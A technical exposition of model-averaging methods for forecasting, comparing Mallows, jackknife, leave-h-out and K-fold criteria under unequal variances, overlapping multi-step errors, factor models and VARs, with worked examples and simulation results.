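The formula is undefined when an observation's leverage equals one. This happens, for example, if a dummy variable marks a single observation, because the remaining data contain no information on the dummy's coefficient. Even at a leverage of one half, the formula multiplies the squared residual by four, so a single unusual observation can determine the weights.

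### The penalty inside the criterion

When leverages are small, $1/(1-p)$ is approximately $1+p$. Writing $\hat e_t(w)$ for the residual of the combination and dropping squares of leverages,

$$n\,\mathrm{CV}(w)\approx\lVert y-P(w)y\rVert^2+2\sum_{m=1}^{M}w(m)\sum_{t=1}^{n}p_t(m)\,\hat e_t(m)\,\hat e_t(w).$$

For a single model the second term is $2\sum_t p_t(m)\hat e_t(m)^2$. Because the leverages sum to $k(m)$, the Mallows penalty for the same model can be written as $2\sum_t p_t(m)s^2$. JMA uses each observation's own squared residual, while Mallows uses one common variance. The correct penalty, from the trace calculation with unequal variances, is $2\sum_t p_t(m)\sigma_t^2$. The Mallows penalty matches this if the variances are all equal or unrelated to the leverages.

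As an example in which leverage and error variance are related, suppose 50 observations have an error variance of 4 and another 50 have a variance of 1. The model has no intercept, and its only regressor is a dummy equal to one for the high-variance observations. The coefficient is the mean of those 50 outcomes, so each of them has a leverage of $1/50$ and the others have none. The correct penalty is $2\times50\times\frac{1}{50}\times4=8$. MMA uses the average variance, about 2.5, so its penalty is about 5. If the dummy marks the low-variance observations instead, the correct penalty is 2 and MMA's is still about 5.

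Now average this model with one that has no regressors and always forecasts zero, and suppose the dummy lowers the sum of squared residuals by 10. The two-model formula from the previous section then gives these weights on the dummy model:

| The dummy marks | Correct penalty | Mallows penalty | Weight with the correct penalty | MMA weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the noisy half | 8 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
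| the quiet half | 2 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

If the residual variances in the two halves are exactly 4 and 1, JMA also gives 0.60 and 0.90. However, its penalty is noisier because it estimates the variance of the marked half from 50 observations instead of 100. Even if all errors were normal with the same variance, the standard error of that estimate would be 20 per cent of the true variance instead of 14 per cent.

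MMA's penalty can be about right even when error variances differ. If both models in the example also contain an intercept, adding the dummy raises every observation's leverage by $1/100$, so the correct extra penalty is 5 whichever half the dummy marks, and MMA adds about that much. The penalty can be wrong again when the groups differ in size. If the models contain an intercept and the noisy group has only 10 observations, the correct extra penalty is 7.4, but MMA adds about 2.6.

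### Hansen and Racine's simulation and earnings data

Hansen and Racine simulated outcomes that depend on a long list of regressors with steadily shrinking coefficients. The first regressor is an intercept and the others are independent standard normal variables. They used samples of 25, 50, 75 and 100 observations and between 9 and 14 nested models, and varied the share of variance the regressors explain from about 0.1 to 0.8. All errors had a standard deviation of 1 in one version and $x_{2t}^2$, the square of the first regressor after the intercept, in the other. Over 10,000 draws they compared JMA with MMA and with selection by AIC, BIC and leave-one-out cross-validation.

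JMA had the lowest risk in every setting, whether the error variances were equal or unequal. Its lead over MMA was small when the variances were equal and vanished as the sample grew, but it was much larger when they were unequal, especially if the regressors explained little of the variation in the outcome.

The design is a severe test of MMA. The error variance is $x_{2t}^4$, which averages 3, so in large samples MMA's penalty is $2\times3$ per coefficient. The penalty for the coefficient on $x_{2t}$ should be twice the average of $x_{2t}^2\times x_{2t}^4$, which is $2\times15$. Every model except the smallest contains this regressor, so MMA gives the smallest model too little weight. This error matters most when the other models improve little on it, which is consistent with the results.

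Hansen and Racine predicted the logarithm of hourly earnings for 526 workers in a 1976 US survey. They split the sample at random 1,000 times, estimated the models on 100 to 500 workers and predicted the rest. In case (i) they averaged thirty models with 1 to 30 coefficients. In case (ii) they averaged eleven models with 2 to 64 coefficients, and the largest model included cubic terms and interactions. The table shows each method's median squared prediction error divided by that of JMA, so values above one favour JMA.

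| Case | Workers used for estimation | AIC selection | BIC selection | Cross-validation selection | MMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (i) | 100 | 1.10 | 1.34 | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| (i) | 200 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| (i) | 500 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| (ii) | 100 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 4.46 |
| (ii) | 200 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| (ii) | 500 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

Apart from the 4.46, most of the differences are small, and with 100 workers in case (ii), selecting one model by cross-validation did slightly better than JMA. Hansen and Racine suspect that MMA failed there because it is sensitive to the variance estimate, which came from a model with 64 coefficients and 100 observations. The gap between fit at old and new regressor values probably also contributed. With normal regressors and no bias, a model with 64 coefficients estimated on 100 observations has a risk of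 $0.64\sigma^2$ in sample and $1.83\sigma^2$ at a new observation, and cubic terms produce more extreme leverages than normal regressors. The 4.46 is therefore better evidence for leaving observations out when models are large than for JMA's handling of unequal variances.

Hansen and Racine did not include equal weights in either comparison. *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging* (Qu, Wang and Zhang, 2025) includes them alongside JMA and MMA in two applications. With 63 models of 414 house prices in Taipei, estimated weights predicted better than equal weights because the larger models were more accurate. Equal weights predicted better for the US equity premium, where each of the 20 models had one predictor.

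### Robust versions of the Mallows penalty

A forecaster can also keep the Mallows criterion and correct its penalty. Liu (2010), in *Generalized Cp Model Averaging for Heteroskedastic Models*, replaced $\sigma^2k(w)$ by $\sum_t p_t(w)\sigma_t^2$, where $p_t(w)$ is the weighted average of the models' leverages. With known variances this makes the criterion unbiased, up to a constant. In practice he used the squared residuals $\hat e_t(M)^2$ of the model with all regressors:

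$$\lVert y-P(w)y\rVert^2+2\sum_{t=1}^{n}p_t(w)\,\hat e_t(M)^2 .$$

Liu and Okui published this approach in 2013 as heteroskedasticity-robust $C_p$ averaging. With the same residuals, its penalty is algebraically identical to Hansen's trace. Unlike JMA's penalty, it takes all residuals from the largest model, which has the least bias but overfits the most. If the error variances are equal and that model has 12 coefficients and 40 observations, its squared residuals are on average 30 per cent smaller than the error variance, and the penalty is too small by the same proportion.

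Liu's simulation used 150 observations and ten nested models. With the unequal variances Hansen and Racine used, the robust criterion did much better than MMA when the regressors explained little. With equal variances, the two performed similarly. Liu drew the regressors once and reused them in all 1,000 replications, so the result depends on how extreme that draw was.

Liu, Okui and Yoshimura (2013) ran a later simulation in *Generalized Least Squares Model Averaging* with almost the same sample size and variances, but they drew new regressors each time and used up to 40 models. To their surprise, MMA performed about as well as JMA and the robust criterion. The advantage of robust weights over MMA is therefore less certain than either of the first two simulations suggests.

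The same paper points out that robust weights don't change the forecasts being averaged, which still come from ordinary least squares. Generalised least squares estimates the coefficients more precisely by giving noisy observations less influence. Liu and colleagues therefore estimated the error variances, re-estimated every model this way and chose the weights with a matching Mallows criterion. When their variance equation had the correct form, this had clearly lower risk than JMA, particularly with many models and weak regressors. When they estimated the variances without assuming a form, the method kept a smaller advantage. If the true variances were equal, it did substantially worse than MMA with 30 or 40 models and weak regressors.

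Zhang, Zou and Carroll (2015), in *Model Averaging Based on Kullback-Leibler Distance*, adapted their criterion to unequal variances. In a simulation with seven nested models, the version that knew the form of the variances generally had the lowest risk. The version that estimated them from residuals performed about as well as JMA overall, with JMA better when the regressors explained little and worse when they explained a lot. A forecaster with a credible model of the variances can thus do better than JMA, but one without it has little reason to use another method.

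### K-fold averaging and the cost of computing

The leverage formula is not exact outside least squares. A logistic regression, which predicts the probability of an event such as a default, has to be estimated again for each omitted observation, so 20 models and 10,000 observations require 200,000 estimations.

K-fold averaging requires fewer estimations because it leaves out groups of observations. The forecaster divides the sample into $K$ folds of equal size and estimates every model $K$ times, each time omitting one fold and predicting it. The weights minimise the total prediction loss over all folds, and the final forecast again uses models estimated on the whole sample. Ten folds reduce the 200,000 estimations to 200, and $K=n$ gives JMA. Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Model averaging prediction by K-fold cross-validation*, developed the method for a broad class of models that includes logistic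 regression. In their simulations it had a lower risk than other averaging methods, and they applied it to credit card defaults.

With fewer folds, each estimation sample is smaller, so the criterion exaggerates the variance of large models. In the running example, the oracle weight on the small model is 0.40 with 100 observations. Five folds leave 80 observations for each estimation, and the oracle weight for that sample size is 0.45. Using 0.45 in the full sample raises the summed risk only from 5.40 to 5.43, so the distortion is harmless here. The distortion grows when the models are large relative to the sample.

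Wan, Fang and Jiang (2025), in *High-Dimensional Model Averaging via Cross-Validation*, extend the method to general loss functions and to models estimated with a penalty on the coefficients, such as the lasso. They allow more models than observations, which makes computing the weights a separate problem. Their greedy algorithm converges faster than earlier greedy algorithms, and in their experiments it lowered the criterion at every step, which the earlier algorithms do not guarantee.

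Another approach keeps the leave-one-out criterion but approximates the repeated estimations. In least squares, the sum of squares is quadratic in the coefficients, so one correction step from the full-sample estimates gives the exact estimates without observation $t$. For other smooth loss functions, a similar step is nearly exact if no single observation has much influence. In *Unified optimal model averaging with a general loss function based on cross-validation*, Yu, Zhang and Liang (2024) use a second-order approximation that also covers repeated measurements on the same person and spatial data, and they prove that it is equivalent to exact leave-one-out averaging in large samples. In *An Efficient Jackknife Model Averaging Method*, Chen, Liao and Xu (2026) do the same for generalised linear models, the class that contains logistic regression. The gap between their approximate weights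 and the exact ones vanishes as the sample grows, and they add a screening step that discards weak models before averaging.

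## Forecasting several periods ahead: leave-h-out averaging

Mallows and leave-one-out averaging both require errors that are uncorrelated over time. Direct forecasts several periods ahead have correlated errors even when the model is correct, so both criteria penalise large models too lightly. Leave-h-out averaging (CVAh) deals with this by omitting a block of neighbouring observations instead of one. At a horizon of one period, it is the same as leave-one-out averaging (JMA).

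### Overlapping errors

Forecasts $h$ periods ahead can be iterated or direct. For an iterated forecast, the forecaster estimates a one-step model and applies it $h$ times, using each forecast as input to the next. For a direct forecast, the forecaster regresses $y_t$ on variables dated $t-h$ or earlier and applies the coefficients to the latest data. Direct forecasts need no new notation, since $x_t$ already stands for variables observable $h$ periods before $t$.

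Hansen (2010), in *Multi-Step Forecast Model Selection*, illustrates the problem with an AR(1), $y_t=\alpha y_{t-1}+u_t$, in which the shocks $u_t$ are independent. Substituting the equation into itself $h-1$ times gives

$$y_t=\alpha^h y_{t-h}+e_t,\qquad e_t=u_t+\alpha u_{t-1}+\dots+\alpha^{h-1}u_{t-h+1}.$$

The error of the direct regression is a weighted sum of the $h$ shocks that arrive after the forecast date, called a moving average of order $h-1$. With quarterly data and $h=4$, a forecast made at the end of 2010 for the last quarter of 2011 misses the shocks of all four quarters of 2011. A forecast made one quarter later, for the first quarter of 2012, misses the last three of those shocks and one new one. The two errors share three shocks, so they tend to have the same sign. Errors four or more quarters apart share no shocks and are uncorrelated.

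If all $h$ shocks have equal weight, errors $j$ periods apart have a correlation of $1-j/h$. The weights are equal when the forecast is of total growth over the next $h$ quarters and each quarter's growth is unpredictable.

### The penalty for overlapping errors

The Mallows penalty rests on the mean of $e'P(m)e$, which equals $\sigma^2k(m)$ for uncorrelated errors of equal variance. With overlapping errors, products of errors up to $h-1$ periods apart no longer average to zero. Hansen shows that the average squared residual $\hat\sigma^2(m)$ then falls short of the MSFE by a different amount:

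$$\mathrm{MSFE}(m)\approx E\left[\hat\sigma^2(m)\right]+\frac{2\sigma^2B(m)}{n},\qquad B(m)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}\left(Q(m)^{-1}\Omega(m)\right)}{\sigma^2},$$

$$Q(m)=E\left[x_t(m)x_t(m)'\right],\qquad \Omega(m)=\sum_{j=-(h-1)}^{h-1}E\left[x_{t-j}(m)x_t(m)'e_{t-j}e_t\right].$$

$B(m)$ replaces the parameter count $k(m)$, and reduces to it when $h=1$ and the variance is constant. It is unrelated to the extra bias $B$ in the two-model formula. $\Omega(m)$ is the large-sample variance of $X(m)'e/\sqrt n$. Its $j=0$ term already appeared in Hansen's trace penalty for unequal variances, and the other terms come from the overlap. Lars Hansen and Hodrick found in 1980 that $\Omega(m)$ also determines the standard errors of regressions with overlapping errors.

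To see the size of the distortion, Hansen supposes that the regressors are independent of the errors and of each other, that each is an AR(1) with coefficient $\rho$, and that the moving-average coefficients are equal. Then

$$\frac Bk=1+2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\rho^j\left(1-\frac jh\right).$$

For $h=4$ and $\rho=0.9$ this is $1+2(0.675+0.405+0.182)=3.52$. As $\rho$ approaches one, it approaches $h$.

| Autocorrelation $\rho$ of the regressors | $B/k$ for $h=1$ | $h=4$ | $h=8$ | $h=12$ |
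|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.06 | 2.50 | 2.67 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.52 | 6.19 | 8.24 |
| limit as $\rho\to1$ | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 |

The overlap does no harm if the regressors are uncorrelated over time. If a regressor moves slowly, a run of similar errors coincides with a run of similar regressor values, and least squares can fit the whole run with one coefficient. With $B/k=3.52$, coefficients estimated on 100 observations are about as uncertain as they would be with 28 independent observations. An intercept never changes, so in this example it counts as $h$ coefficients.

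In the running example, $\sigma^2=1$ and the models have 2 and 6 coefficients, with squared biases of 7 and 1. Suppose the forecast is now for four periods ahead and each coefficient adds 3.52 to the variance instead of 1. The large model's extra variance rises from 4 to 14.1, so its oracle weight falls from 0.60 to $6/(6+14.1)=0.30$. But its MMA weight rises, because the extra regressors absorb more noise. They now lower the sum of squared residuals by 20.1 on average, and at that value the MMA weight is $1-4/20.1=0.80$. The summed risk is 12.3 with the oracle weights, 13.1 with equal weights, 14.0 with the small model alone and 17.3 with the MMA weights.

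Leave-one-out averaging has the same problem. Its built-in penalty, $2\sum_tp_t(m)\hat e_t(m)^2$, estimates only the $j=0$ term of $\Omega(m)$. The estimation omits $y_t$ but still uses $y_{t-1}$ and $y_{t+1}$, whose errors each share $h-1$ of their $h$ shocks with $e_t$. The prediction of $y_t` therefore still depends on most of the noise in $y_t$ and looks more accurate than a real forecast would be.

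In autoregressions the distortion is smaller than the table implies. The formula's logic still applies, because $e_t$ contains only shocks that arrive after the date of the regressors. For an AR(1) with $\alpha=0.9$ and $h=4$, the intercept counts as 3.9 coefficients and the first lag as 3.5. Each further lag counts as one, because the part of it that nearer lags don't explain is uncorrelated over time. Hansen makes a related point about the classical theory of lag selection, which compares an AR($k$) with an AR($k+1$) as $k$ grows. The usual penalty is about right in such comparisons, so the proofs that support the AIC may not conflict with his result.

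### The leave-h-out criterion

To predict $y_t$, the forecaster estimates model $m$ without any observation fewer than $h$ periods away from $t$. Call the prediction error $\tilde e_{t,h}(m)$. The CVAh weights minimise

$$\mathrm{CV}_h(w)=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\left(\sum_{m=1}^Mw(m)\,\tilde e_{t,h}(m)\right)^2$$

over the unit simplex, which is again a quadratic programme. The omitted observations run from $t-h+1$ to $t+h-1$, so there are $2h-1$ of them, or 7 for $h=4$. Hansen's working paper prints the number as $2h+1$, but this is a slip, as the set it lists has $2h-1$ members. Near either end of the sample the block is shorter. For the first observation it contains only $h$ periods.

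Cheng and Hansen (2015), in *Forecasting with factor-augmented regression*, explain why leave-h-out cross-validation naturally imitates a direct forecast. At period $n$, the latest outcome that can enter the regression is $y_n$, while the target is $y_{n+h}$. The forecaster has to leave out every observation fewer than $h$ periods from the target because none of them exists yet. The error of a real $h$-step forecast is therefore exactly a leave-h-out prediction error, and $\mathrm{CV}_h$ averages such errors over the sample.

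The criterion needs no penalty, by an extension of the argument for JMA. The leave-h-out predictions are linear in $y$, and the matrix that maps $y$ to them has zeros in every position $(t,s)$ with $|t-s|<h$. The covariance matrix of the errors has zeros in all the other positions. The elementwise products of the two matrices are therefore all zero, so the term that biased the squared residuals disappears. Liao and Tsay (2020), in *Optimal Multistep VAR Forecast Averaging*, use this pattern to prove unbiasedness. As with JMA, the argument is only approximate when the regressors include lagged outcomes.

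Hansen reaches the same conclusion by expanding $\mathrm{CV}_h$, which contains a penalty of approximately $2\,\mathrm{tr}(\hat Q^{-1}\hat\Omega)/n$, where $\hat\Omega$ is a sample version of $\Omega$ that includes the cross terms. A forecaster could also estimate this trace and put it into the Mallows criterion, but $\mathrm{CV}_h$ includes the penalty automatically.

Hansen's theorem states that the expected criterion equals the MSFE plus a term that vanishes as $n$ grows. This is weak as stated, because the ordinary average of squared residuals falls short of the MSFE by $2\sigma^2B/n$, which also vanishes. The proof gives a stronger result, a gap of order $n^{-3/2}$, which is smaller than the penalty. However, the paper is a preliminary draft with sketched proofs, and Hansen notes that one step, replacing the newest regressors with those in the sample, needs more careful justification.

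The theory holds $h$ fixed while $n$ grows, but in short samples the omitted block is a large share of the data. With 50 observations and $h=12$, a prediction in the middle of the sample uses 27 observations, whereas the actual forecast uses all 50. As in K-fold averaging with few folds, the criterion then shifts weight to small models. Its penalty is also noisy, because it adds up $2h-1$ estimated terms, some of them negative. If the residuals tend to alternate in sign, the total can be negative, and the criterion then favors extra regressors.

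### Computing the leave-h-out errors

As with JMA, one regression per model is enough. In the full sample, the residuals are orthogonal to the regressors, so the sum of $x_j\hat e_j$ over the observations that remain is minus the same sum over the omitted ones. Solving the least-squares equations for the remaining observations gives the change in the coefficients, and hence

$$\tilde e_{t,h}=\hat e_t+x_t'\left(\sum_{|j-t|\ge h}x_jx_j'\right)^{-1}\sum_{|j-t|<h}x_j\hat e_j .$$

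For example, let the model be a plain mean and the data 1, 2, 6, 5 and 1. The mean is 3, and the residuals of the middle three observations are $-1$, 3 and 2. For $h=2$, the prediction of the third observation omits all three. The two remaining values average 1, so the prediction error is $6-1=5$. The formula gives the same result, $3+(-1+3+2)/2=5$. Leaving out only the third observation gives an error of 3.75, because the neighbouring 5 raises the prediction.

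An equivalent formula uses the block $P_{t,h}$ of the matrix $P(m)$ that belongs to the omitted observations, and the vector $\hat e_{t:h}$ of their ordinary residuals. The leave-h-out error is the element for period $t$ in

$$\left(I-P_{t,h}\right)^{-1}\hat e_{t:h}.$$

For $h=1$ this is the leverage formula. For each observation, the first formula inverts a matrix with $k$ rows and the second inverts one with $2h-1$ rows, so the second takes less computation if $2h-1$ is less than $k$.

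### Hansen's simulations

In a working paper, Hansen used simulations to find how much weight an estimated model should get at different horizons. He simulated 100,000 samples of 50 observations from an AR(1) with coefficient $\alpha$, and combined the direct least-squares forecast with a forecast of zero, the mean of the series. At one step, the best weight on the least-squares forecast was close to one for every value of $\alpha$ he tried. It fell as the horizon lengthened, and at twelve steps it was close to zero unless $\alpha$ was very large. The coefficient in the $h$-step forecast, $\alpha^h$, shrinks towards zero as the horizon lengthens, so there is less to gain from estimating it.

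The main experiments compare five forecasts: least squares with all regressors, selection by leave-one-out and by leave-h-out, and averaging by each of the two criteria. Selection picks either the full model or a forecast of zero, and averaging weights the two. In the first design, $h=4$ and there are eight regressors, an intercept and seven AR(1) variables with autoregressive coefficient 0.9. Only the intercept has a non-zero coefficient, and Hansen varied its size. Leave-h-out averaging (CVAh) had the lowest MSFE at every size, by a substantial margin.

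This design is close to the worst case for the usual penalty. By the formula for $B$, the intercept counts as 4 coefficients and the other regressors as 3.52 each, for a total of 28.7 instead of 8. With 50 observations, estimating the full model adds variance equal to more than half the noise variance. A criterion that penalizes the full model for only 8 coefficients will often select it or give it a large weight.

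In the second design the data come from an AR(1), and the full model regresses $y_t$ on an intercept and three lags, for $h=4$, 8 and 12. CVAh had the lowest MSFE in nearly all cases. The exception was $h=4$ with a large $\alpha$, and the methods differed less at that horizon. At the longer horizons with large $\alpha$, the leave-h-out methods beat the leave-one-out methods by a wide margin. For $h=4$ and $\alpha=0.9$, the correct penalty counts the four coefficients as 9.4, so the usual penalty is off by 5.4 coefficients, compared with 20.7 in the first design.

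The results show that the omitted block matters when the horizon is long and the data are persistent. They provide less evidence on how CVAh compares with simple alternatives. Hansen did not include equal weights, and the forecast of zero in the second design is a better fallback than a forecaster would have in practice, because the simulated series has mean zero.

The approximations behind the criterion also become less accurate as $\alpha$ approaches one. They require stationary data. For a series with a stochastic trend, which wanders without returning to a fixed mean, in-sample risk no longer approximates forecast risk. *Multistep Forecast Averaging with Stochastic and Deterministic Trends* (2023) studies forecast averaging for trending series.

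### Models with estimated factors

Macroeconomic forecasters often have a hundred or more indicators and summarise them in a few common factors. If $X_{it}$ is indicator $i$ in period $t$, the factor model is $X_{it}=\lambda_i'F_t+v_{it}$, where $F_t$ contains the factors, $\lambda_i$ the indicator's response to them, and $v_{it}$ the part specific to that indicator. The forecaster estimates the unobserved $F_t$ by principal components, the weighted averages of the indicators that account for most of their joint variation, and then regresses $y_t$ on past factors and on its own lags. The candidate models differ in how many factors and lags they include.

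The factors are thus regressors measured with error, which generally changes the distribution of the estimated coefficients. Bai and Ng showed in 2006 that this effect is negligible if the number of indicators $N$ grows fast enough that $\sqrt n/N$ tends to zero. Cheng and Hansen find that the weighting criteria do not need a correction for this error.

Part of the argument is exact if the regressions contain no lags of $y$. The estimated factors then depend only on the indicators, so $P(m)$ does not depend on $y$, and the trace calculation behind the Mallows penalty holds for estimated factors as for any other regressors. Errors in the factors make the forecasts worse, but they raise the Mallows criterion by the same amount. The criterion therefore estimates the risk of forecasts made with the estimated factors, not with the true ones.

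When the regressors include lags of $y$, Cheng and Hansen use a large-sample argument. As both $N$ and $n$ grow, the estimated factors span nearly the same space as the true ones, and the difference drops out of the limit. The Mallows criterion is an asymptotically unbiased estimate of the MSFE for one-step forecasts with a constant error variance. The leave-h-out criterion is asymptotically unbiased for any horizon, even with unequal variances. Neither result restricts how fast $N$ grows relative to $n$.

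Cheng and Hansen state that they do not prove optimality. Both theorems concern a fixed number of models and a weight vector chosen in advance, so they do not cover the weights that minimise the criterion. The leave-h-out theorem is also too coarse to rank the criteria. It describes the gap between criterion and risk only up to terms smaller than $n^{-1/2}$, while the penalties that distinguish the criteria are of order $1/n$. The same result would hold for squared residuals without any penalty. The support for preferring CVAh to JMA at long horizons comes from Hansen's expansion and from simulations, including Cheng and Hansen's own.

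The theory also assumes that the forecaster knows the true number of factors and that no model uses more than that. The application to US data, however, averages models with up to 50 factors in one exercise and up to 100 in another.

Djogbenou (2017), in *Model Selection in Factor-Augmented Regressions with Estimated Factors*, studies leave-one-out cross-validation as a way to find the smallest set of estimated factors that captures the relevant ones. In his simulations, the method often picked too many. The error in the estimated factors vanishes in large samples, but in finite ones it considerably lowered the chance of finding the smallest set, especially with far fewer indicators than periods. This doesn't contradict Cheng and Hansen's result, because his target is the right set of factors, not the lowest forecast error. It does show that asymptotically negligible error can still matter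 in a small panel.

### Vector autoregressions

A vector autoregression of order $p$, or VAR($p$), forecasts $K$ variables together by regressing each on the last $p$ values of all of them. Each lag adds $K^2$ coefficients, so a system with three variables and four lags has 36, and the choice of lag length matters a great deal. Liao and Tsay average VARs of different orders, using one criterion for iterated forecasts and another for direct forecasts.

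For iterated forecasts, they extend the Mallows criterion to several variables. Let $\hat e_t(w)$ be the vector of the $K$ combined one-step residuals and $\tilde\Sigma$ the error covariance matrix estimated from the largest model. The weights minimise

$$\sum_t\hat e_t(w)'\,\tilde\Sigma^{-1}\hat e_t(w)+2K^2\sum_pw(p)\,p .$$

The inverse covariance matrix puts variables with different units on a common scale and allows for correlation between their errors. With $K=1$ this is the ordinary Mallows criterion divided by $s^2$. The forecaster uses the same weights at every horizon, although they are chosen to target the one-step error. Liao and Tsay conjecture that these weights are not the best for longer horizons, but leave the proof to future work.

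For direct forecasts, "Optimal Multi-step VAR Forecast Averaging" replaces the residuals with vectors of leave-h-out errors and drops the penalty, so each horizon has its own weights. Refitting every model for every observation would take time proportional to the square of the sample size. The paper's *Online Supplementary Material* extends Hansen's computing formula to VARs, which makes the time proportional to the sample size.

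Whether iterated or direct forecasts are better depends on whether the models are right. Iterating a correct model uses the data more efficiently. For an AR(1) and $h=2$, the variance of the estimated two-step coefficient is about $4\alpha^2(1-\alpha^2)/n$ when it is the square of the one-step estimate and $(1-\alpha^2)(1+3\alpha^2)/n$ when it is estimated directly. With $\alpha=0.5$ these are $0.75/n$ and $1.31/n$. If the model is wrong, iteration repeats its error at every step, while the direct regression at least estimates the best coefficients for its own horizon.

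Liao and Tsay's simulations show both effects. They generated two-variable systems that departed from a VAR(1) to varying degrees, averaged VARs with a maximum lag ranging from 3 to 15, and forecast up to twelve periods ahead. With 100 observations and no departure or a mild one, iterated averaging with Mallows weights did best overall. Equal weights on the iterated forecasts did about as well when there were no more than five models. When the departure was severe and the models had at most three lags, direct averaging with leave-h-out weights had an MSFE up to 31 per cent lower than iterated averaging. With up to 15 lags, the longer models could approximate the true process, and iterated averaging was again slightly more accurate at every horizon beyond the first.

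Much of the 31 per cent gain came from forecasting directly, since direct forecasts from the largest model alone, without averaging, also beat the iterated methods by a wide margin in those cases. Isolating the effect of the leave-h-out weights would require comparing them with Mallows weights on the same direct forecasts.

Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Model averaging based on leave-subject-out cross-validation for vector autoregressions*, propose another criterion for VARs and derive how fast its weights approach those that minimise the expected squared error.

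### An autocovariance-corrected Mallows criterion

CVAh changes only the weights and keeps the least-squares estimates. In *Toward optimal model averaging in regression models with time series errors*, Cheng, Ing and Yu (2015) change the estimates too, by applying generalised least squares to errors that are correlated over time. Liu and colleagues used the same method for unequal variances.

Let $\Sigma$ be the $n\times n$ covariance matrix of the errors. If the forecaster knew it, she could multiply the outcomes and the regressors by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. The transformed errors are uncorrelated and have a variance of one, so the original Mallows derivation applies to the transformed data. With $\hat\mu(w)$ for the weighted average of the models' generalised least-squares fits, the criterion is

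$$\left(y-\hat\mu(w)\right)'\Sigma^{-1}\left(y-\hat\mu(w)\right)+2\sum_{m=1}^Mw(m)k(m).$$

The penalty is back to counting parameters, because the correction now sits in the first term.

In practice $\Sigma$ is unknown and has as many rows as there are observations. Cheng and colleagues first run an ordinary regression with many regressors, then fit autoregressions to its residuals. This splits each error into a part that earlier errors predict and a part that is new. They estimate $\Sigma^{-1}$ from the autoregressive coefficients and the variances of the new parts. If the autocorrelation dies out exponentially, the order of the autoregression only needs to grow with the logarithm of the sample size.

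The method has two problems when applied to direct forecasts. Cheng and colleagues assume that the errors are independent of the regressors, which rules out lagged values of $y$. In a direct autoregression, the shocks in $e_{t-j}$ also enter later regressors. Generalised least squares combines data from neighbouring periods, so its transformed errors are correlated with its transformed regressors, which biases the coefficients. The theory also requires errors that an autoregression can represent, which excludes the moving average with equal coefficients in Hansen's example.

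Their loss function also measures how well the average recovers the regression function $\mu$, not how well it forecasts $y$. If the errors stay correlated beyond the forecast horizon, a forecaster could use recent residuals to predict the next error, but the criterion does not account for this.

The method therefore suits regressions on outside variables when the regression errors are persistent for reasons other than overlap. *Model averaging by jackknife criterion in models with dependent data* (Zhang, Wan and Zou, 2013) keeps the leave-one-out criterion for dependent data and allows lagged outcomes among the regressors, but its framework excludes generalised least-squares fits with an estimated $\Sigma$. For direct forecasts from a series' own past, CVAh remains the more natural choice.

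## Restrictions on the weights and the set of models

MMA, JMA and CVAh all choose weights by the same kind of minimisation. Before running it, the forecaster has to decide which weights to allow and which models to average.

### The quadratic programme

Put the models' errors in a matrix $E$ with one row per observation and one column per model. These are ordinary residuals for MMA, leave-one-out errors for JMA and leave-h-out errors for CVAh. The weights solve

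$$\min_w\; w'E'E\,w+2b'w\qquad\text{subject to}\quad w(m)\ge 0,\quad \sum_{m=1}^M w(m)=1,$$

where $b(m)=s^2k(m)$ for MMA and $b=0$ for the leave-out criteria. A solver needs only $E'E$ and $b$. For thirteen autoregressions, that means 91 distinct sums of products and 13 penalties, however long the sample is. The solver returns the thirteen weights.

Because the weights sum to one, $2b'w$ equals $w'(b\mathbf 1'+\mathbf 1b')w$, so every criterion, including its penalty, can be written as $w'Aw$ with $A=E'E+b\mathbf 1'+\mathbf 1b'$. Let $c(m)=\sum_l A(m,l)\,w(l)$, which is half the rate at which the criterion rises with $w(m)$. At the minimum, all models with positive weight have the same $c(m)$, equal to $w'Aw$, since otherwise moving a little weight from a model with a higher $c(m)$ to one with a lower $c(m)$ would reduce the criterion. Models with zero weight have a $c(m)$ at least as high.

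For the leave-out criteria, $c(m)/n$ is the average product of model $m$'s errors and the combination's errors, and the common value is the combination's mean squared error. Whether a model gets any weight thus depends on its accuracy and on how closely its errors follow those of the other models. Suppose two models have mean squared leave-one-out errors of 1 and 1.5. The less accurate model gets weight only if the average product of their errors is below 1, which means a correlation below 0.82. Its weight is 0.14 if the average product is 0.9, and exactly zero if the average product is 1.1.

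### Why many weights are exactly zero

When the average product is 1.1, the criterion's minimum among weights that sum to one is at $4/3$ and $-1/3$. The simplex excludes negative weights, so the solution gives the second model a weight of zero. With more models, if the minimum over all weights that sum to one lies outside the simplex, the solution is on the simplex's boundary, where at least one weight is zero. When there are many similar models, that minimum rarely has only positive weights, so zeros are common.

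*On the sparsity of Mallows model averaging estimator* (Feng, Liu and Okui, 2020) rewrites MMA as a lasso whose regressors are the models' fitted values. The penalty on $|w(m)|$ is proportional to $s^2k(m)$, so large models are more likely to get zero weight. But the non-negativity constraint alone is enough to produce zero weights. If all models have the same number of coefficients, the penalty is the same everywhere on the simplex and doesn't affect the weights, and JMA produces zeros without any penalty.

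In their simulations, Feng and colleagues used 500 observations and averaged the models formed from all subsets of up to 15 regressors, nine of them relevant. With 12 or 15 regressors, almost all models that omitted a relevant regressor got zero weight, as did more than three quarters of the models that contained all the relevant regressors and some useless ones.

A zero weight is not always evidence against a model, because the solution may not be unique. If two regressors are uncorrelated in the sample, averaging the two one-regressor models equally halves both coefficients. Averaging the empty model and the two-regressor model equally does the same, with the same number of effective parameters. The Mallows criterion therefore has the same value for both pairs, and the solver's starting point may decide which pair gets the weight, but the forecast is the same.

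### Five restrictions compared

Zou and colleagues compare five sets of allowed weights. The table summarises their results for weights that minimise squared errors. These results assume that some weight vector exactly reproduces the predictable part of the outcome.

| Restriction | Bias | Variance | Unique solution | Exact zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | smallest | largest, no upper limit | if no forecast is a linear combination of the others | no |
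| Sum to one | larger | smaller than with no restriction, but no upper limit | same condition | no |
| Each between 0 and 1 | larger | upper limit proportional to the number of models | same condition | often |
| Unit simplex | largest | lowest upper limit | same condition | often |
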